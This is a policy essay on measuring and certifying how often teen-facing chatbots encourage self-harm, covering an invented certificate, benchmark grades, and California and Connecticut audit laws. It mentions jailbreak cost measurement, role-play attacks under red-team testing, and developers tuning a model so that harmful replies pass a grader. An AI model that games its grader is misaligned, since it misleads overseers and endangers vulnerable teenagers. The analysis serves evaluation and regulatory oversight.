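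Effort can also be measured in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Money is a sensible measure when software does most of the attacking. For self-harm, hours are probably better, since a teenager has plenty of time and hardly any money.

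### A model certificate

An operator could put a failure rate and a measure of how much effort an attack takes in the same certificate. The example below is for an imaginary chatbot with six million teenage users.

| Item | Entry (all figures invented) |
|---|---|
| System | Release 4.2 with teenage settings: the model, system instructions, memory settings and classifier thresholds in the app |
| Failure | A conversation with at least one reply that a competent rater, knowing everything the system could draw on, would expect to make self-harm or suicide more attractive, more acceptable or easier for a young person in the user's state |
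| Users and period | Ages 13 to 17, United States, in English, 1 March to 29 May 2027 |
| Conversations with detected risk | 80,000 sampled from 400,000; 2 failures; rate below 1 in 10,000 |
| Those with more than 200 messages | 3,000 of the 80,000; 1 failure; rate below 1 in 500 |
| All other conversations | 300,000 sampled from 40 million; no failures; rate below 1 in 80,000 |
| Confidence | 95 per cent for each bound, assuming that the grader catches 80 per cent of failures |
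| Simple workarounds | 1,000 simulated conversations, all read by clinicians; 3 failures; rate below 0.8 per cent |
| Skilled attack | 300 hours by six professional testers; first failure after 41 hours; 4 failures in all |
| Over-refusal | 1.8 per cent of 5,000 harmless conversations about painful subjects |
| Known failures | Both failures in real conversations validated a wish to die; all four under skilled attack occurred in role-play |
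| Expiry | After 90 days, or on any change to the system |
| Monitoring | A new random sample of 10,000 conversations with detected risk every month |
| Withdrawal | If a monthly sample contains 4 confirmed failures, minors move to a restricted version within 24 hours |

The main bound comes from the formula for two failures, adjusted for a grader that misses a fifth of them:

6.30 / (0.8 × 80,000) ≈ 0.0001

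The best estimate of the rate is lower, about 1 in 32,000, but the sample is too small to certify that. The bound is 20 times weaker for conversations of more than 200 messages. That row is the relevant one for a parent whose child talks to the chatbot for hours.

The row for all other conversations matters more than its low rate suggests. At the certified limit, there could be 40 failures in 90 days among conversations with detected risk and 500 among the rest, because the rest are 100 times as numerous and the detector will have missed some teenagers who only hinted at despair. If an operator published only the figure for conversations with detected risk, the figure would be accurate but could leave out most of the failures.

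The withdrawal rule has to distinguish bad luck from a real increase in the failure rate. If the chatbot fails at the certified limit, a monthly sample will contain one failure on average, and the grader will find an average of 0.8. The chance of finding four or more is about 1 per cent. If the failure rate rises tenfold, that chance is about 96 per cent. The rule would catch a large increase within a month or so and would seldom shut down a chatbot that had stayed within its limit. A smaller increase could go unnoticed for longer.

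The operator should rehearse the withdrawal. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, 42 state attorneys general urged AI companies to use recall procedures "with provable track records of success". The restricted version should keep its crisis referrals, since some teenagers will be in danger when the operator switches to it.

A new release cannot have this certificate on its first day, because nobody has used it yet. The operator could begin with a provisional certificate based on simulated users and offer the release to a small share of teenagers. Those teenagers would in effect be testing it, and their parents should know that. Once every user had the new release, this operator could collect 80,000 conversations with detected risk in 18 days. A small operator might not collect that many before its next update, and would then have to certify a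 weaker bound.

No single person could honestly sign the whole document. A company officer would certify that release 4.2 was running throughout and that the auditor had seen all other tests. The auditor would sign for the sampling and the arithmetic, a senior clinician for the ratings, and the head of the testing team for the hours spent testing. A summary for parents might read, "In spring 2027 this chatbot encouraged self-harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations where we detected a risk, but it can still do so."

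### What AILuminate grades measure

The nearest existing thing to a numerical certificate is AILuminate v1.0, a benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that develops tests for AI systems. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes how the benchmark sends single prompts to a model and uses other models to judge the replies. Suicide and self-harm is one of its 12 hazard categories, and a reply violates it if the reply would "enable, encourage, or endorse" intentional self-harm. That covers urging, endorsing and facilitating, but perhaps not validating a wish to die. MLCommons gives each model an overall grade and one for each category.

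| Grade | Violating replies |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1 per cent |
| Very Good | Less than half as many as the reference system |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times as many |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many |
| Poor | More than 3 times as many |

MLCommons was still showing this scale in June 2026. The reference system is a composite of the two safest models that are free to download and have fewer than 15 billion parameters, so only "Excellent" corresponds to a fixed rate. If the reference system gives violating replies to 2 per cent of prompts, a "Good" model does so for between 1 and 3 per cent. If the reference system improves, the same model can drop to "Fair" without changing.

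Even an "Excellent" grade would not support a claim of "below 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence" for self-harm. According to MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*, the official test has 12,000 private prompts. If MLCommons divides them evenly, each category has 1,000, and a model with no violations in 1,000 replies has a violation rate below about 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Supporting the 0.1 per cent claim would require about 3,000 self-harm prompts with no violations.

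MLCommons warns that its benchmark uses artificial prompts and doesn't cover sustained conversations, and that a good grade does not mean a system is "risk free". It has published results for 15 systems, most of them from 2024, and graded none "Excellent". Mistral Large moved from "Fair" to "Good" when MLCommons tested it with output moderation, which is a good reason for a certificate to list the safeguards as well as the model.

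### Audits in California and standards in Connecticut

California's SB 1119 requires audits, but they will mostly certify what the operator did rather than how often its chatbot failed. The version that the Assembly committee analysed in July 2026 required annual audits and rules for them written by the attorney general, but the legislature dropped both requirements. Under the enacted text, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), an operator needs its first audit by 1 January 2029, or before it first releases a chatbot if that is later, and another every two years. It also needs one before a substantial modification if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. An operator could therefore release two dozen monthly updates between audits, as long as its own staff found no increase in that risk.

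The auditor must report whether the operator "has established and adhered to policies and practices" that comply with the law. The report must describe the operator's safeguards and document how it tested them, but the law doesn't require a failure rate, a minimum sample or a confidence level. It gives auditors access to the documents they reasonably need and does not mention users' conversations. The public will see only a high-level summary. The attorney general will receive a fuller summary, which a company officer must attest is accurate. The attorney general can also obtain the full report "for cause".

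The legislature wrote two versions of the audit section. One requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury, but it applies only if a companion bill, AB 1405, failed. AB 1405 passed, so auditors instead sign and date a statement that they conducted the audit according to that law's rules (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An auditor can truthfully sign this statement even if the chatbot fails far too often.

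An operator could still publish something close to the model certificate under SB 1119. From July 2027, operators must assess the risks of each new or substantially modified chatbot, summarise the results of their evaluations and describe their methods. They could also include a bound on the failure rate, the sample size and a list of known failures. But a company that reports its failure rate may look worse than a competitor that reports only its policies, so few are likely to do so unless legislators require it of everyone.

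From January 2027, Connecticut will require operators to have measures that "meet or exceed industry standards", but it does not define those standards. An operator might cite an AILuminate grade of "Good", which MLCommons describes as a competitive level of safety given the state of the art. The attorney general could answer that the benchmark tests replies to single prompts and shows little about measures for protecting minors in long conversations. A certificate with agreed items would give both sides a better basis for arguing about whether an operator's measures meet the standard.

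Other proposals for youth safety also relied on audits. The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), a ballot measure that OpenAI and Common Sense Media later dropped, would have required independent audits of AI companies' compliance, with reports to the state. The 42 attorneys general went further and asked companies to let academics and civil society groups test systems before release and publish their findings without the company's approval. That would provide a useful check on certificates, because outsiders could publish a failure rate much higher than the certified one if they found it.

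### Separate thresholds for use and attack

If legislators set a pass mark, they will need one for ordinary use and another for attack. MLCommons tested 39 models with jailbreaks, and all did worse than in its ordinary safety test. A limit of one failure in 10,000 under skilled attack would exclude every general chatbot, but a limit lenient enough for attacks would allow a great many failures with children who never tried to get round the safeguards.

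The two results also use different units: failures per conversation and hours of work per failure. A regulator might require a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 conversations in ordinary use and no more than one failure per 20 hours of professional attack. The imaginary chatbot, with four failures in 300 hours, would pass the attack test. Assuming the testers' chance of success stays constant, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about one per 33 hours.

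The boundary between use and attack changes whenever a professional's trick spreads among teenagers. Testers can add each widely shared trick to the simple workarounds in the certificate, but they would have to do so quickly, and the certificate would be out of date until they did.

Testing for attacks is also less mature. MLCommons says that version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark covers only single exchanges and that its graders' error rates are "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions". Deciding whether a chatbot may talk to children is a high-stakes decision, so clinicians should read the replies themselves until the graders improve.

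### Who chooses an acceptable rate

According to a California State Senate press release, SB 1119 aims to ensure that no child dies because of a chatbot again. But the law requires "reasonable measures" to prevent encouragement of self-harm, and it leaves judges and jurors to decide how many failures that standard allows.

Someone other than the developer or a jury could decide beforehand what failure rate is acceptable. MLCommons calls its threshold of 0.1 per cent the "current ideal goal", but it chose that figure for test prompts, not for children in distress. At ChatGPT's scale, that rate would mean about 1,200 failures a week among users who express suicidal thoughts. Engineers can estimate which rate is achievable and how many conversations would be blocked to achieve it. They have no special authority to decide whether that rate is acceptable, and their employers have a financial interest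 in the answer. Jurors have no such interest, but they decide after a death, with hindsight.

A public regulator is the best candidate to set the limit, as it was for medicine bottles. It can hear from bereaved parents, clinicians, and teenagers who find chatbots helpful, publish its reasons, and tighten the limit as the technology improves. Legislators should set its aims, so that the people responsible for the choice have to face voters.

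Some people will object to any published tolerance for failure. Parents whose child received one of the permitted harmful responses would learn that the state had allowed for it in advance. Companies might stop improving their models once they reached the limit, and their lawyers would quote it in court. The number would also look more exact than it is, since a change in the definition of failure can shift the failure rate twentyfold. A company could meet the limit by persuading the regulator to adopt a narrower definition.

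Most of these objections apply to declaring a rate acceptable, not to publishing a measured one, and keeping the rate secret would not reduce the number of failures. A law could require every operator to publish the bound on its failure rate but set no acceptable level. Parents could then compare chatbots, companies would still have a reason to improve, and a jury could decide that even the lowest bound was too high.

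Publication alone doesn't settle when a chatbot must be withdrawn. Any rule for that has to set how many failures to tolerate, and the model certificate allows up to three confirmed failures in a monthly sample. A rule that required withdrawal after a single failure would have removed the imaginary chatbot during its first 90 days, and would eventually remove every general chatbot that enough teenagers used. Legislators who think that result is right should openly ban such chatbots for minors, while others should set a number, explain it and lower it when they can.

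### Safe harbour, evidence or neither

A company that obtains a certificate may want legal protection in return. One form of protection is a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. According to the law firm Pillsbury, an early draft of California's SB 813 contained one. It would have given developers with a certificate from an approved private body a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, unless they had caused the harm through intentional misconduct.

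The legislature removed the safe harbour. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted law, which makes an audit that follows a standard identified under it "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The law doesn't require audits. It directs a state agency to develop criteria for approving expert auditors by 2028, and to publish a statement that these criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

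Supporters of a safe harbour can argue that it would reward testing. A test report can hurt a company in court, so a lawyer might advise against commissioning one unless it gave the company some legal protection. A clear rule would also let a careful operator admit teenagers without fearing that one bad reply could ruin the business.

But a lawsuit is about one of the hundreds of thousands of conversations that a certificate describes. The imaginary chatbot could have failed 40 users at risk while complying with every item. A safe harbour would leave their families without compensation, even if the fault had almost nothing to do with what the certificate accurately described. For example, the operator might have ignored repeated warnings about a particular child, as the Raines allege OpenAI did.

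If a court refused to admit certificates at all, a company would get no credit for thorough testing, which is also a defect of the incapability standard. The court might worry that an official-looking document from a paid auditor would impress jurors too much, but jurors regularly hear from paid experts, and the family's lawyers can question the auditor about the sample and the grader.

It is better to treat the certificate as evidence of care, and the Connecticut General Assembly put a useful model for this in the same Act as its chatbot rules. Under the Act, when someone alleges discrimination by hiring software, a court may consider the employer's tests for bias, including their "quality, efficacy, recency and scope", the results, and how the employer responded. A judge who applied the same list to a chatbot would give little weight to an expired certificate. If a certificate listed a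 failure that the operator had never tried to fix, it would count against the operator.

A good certificate should help an operator more against a state penalty than against a family's claim. Under SB 1119, a public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. An operator that measured its failure rate honestly and acted on the results would have a strong answer to a charge of negligence. But the law's duties add to those under other laws, so an operator that passes an audit still has its duties in tort.

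### Tuning to the test and paying the auditor

Developers can train a chatbot to do well on any test they have seen. MLCommons publishes 12,000 practice prompts and keeps the 12,000 official ones private, so a model that does much better on the practice prompts has probably been tuned to them. A company can record the private prompts when they reach its servers, so testers should replace them regularly. SB 1119 also offers some protection by requiring an operator that relied only on public benchmarks to justify that decision.

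Real conversations are much harder to prepare for, because the operator doesn't know which ones the auditor will draw. But the operator can still tune its chatbot to the grader. If developers train a model against the grader that will later certify it, the model may learn to write harmful replies that the grader passes. The auditor should use a grader that the operator has never had access to, and have clinicians read a random selection of the conversations the grader approves.

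The choice of auditor is just as important. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, Ramos reports. It forbids auditors to negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version would also have barred them from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The legislature replaced both 12-month restrictions with a general ban on interests that could reasonably be expected to impair independence.

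Operators will still pay for their own audits. SB 813 bars the auditors it covers from accepting fees that depend on the result, but an auditor that hopes for another contract in two years has a reason to please the operator. The state could remove much of that pressure by charging operators a fee and assigning auditors from the register. It would then have to make sure the auditors it assigned were competent, which may be difficult at first.

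In CalChamber's *CalChmaber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026), a group of trade associations called the market for AI audits insufficient. It also objected that auditors would have to guess how a hypothetical child would react to a reply, and that "severe" emotional harm is highly subjective. The objection about subjectivity is fair for emotional harm in general, but weaker for encouragement of self-harm, where trained clinicians with a clear rubric agree reasonably well, though far from perfectly.

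California's accountants told the Assembly committee that such work is already part of their profession, and AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from some of its requirements. Accountants are well qualified to check records, samples and conflicts of interest, but they would need clinicians to judge whether a reply validated a wish to die and statisticians to calculate the bound.

TechNet, a technology trade group, argued that outside audits are expensive, expose confidential information and do not necessarily make products safer than good internal testing. That may be true of audits that only check whether policies exist. But an outside audit that measures the failure rate gives parents and courts a figure that the operator did not choose, which internal testing cannot do.

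Cost is a more serious problem for small companies. Until 2032, SB 1119 exempts operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its audits, so the audits will probably not cover many services built specifically for companionship. Exempt operators must still assess their risks and take reasonable measures, but even a small operator willing to seek certification would have too few conversations to certify more than a weak bound.
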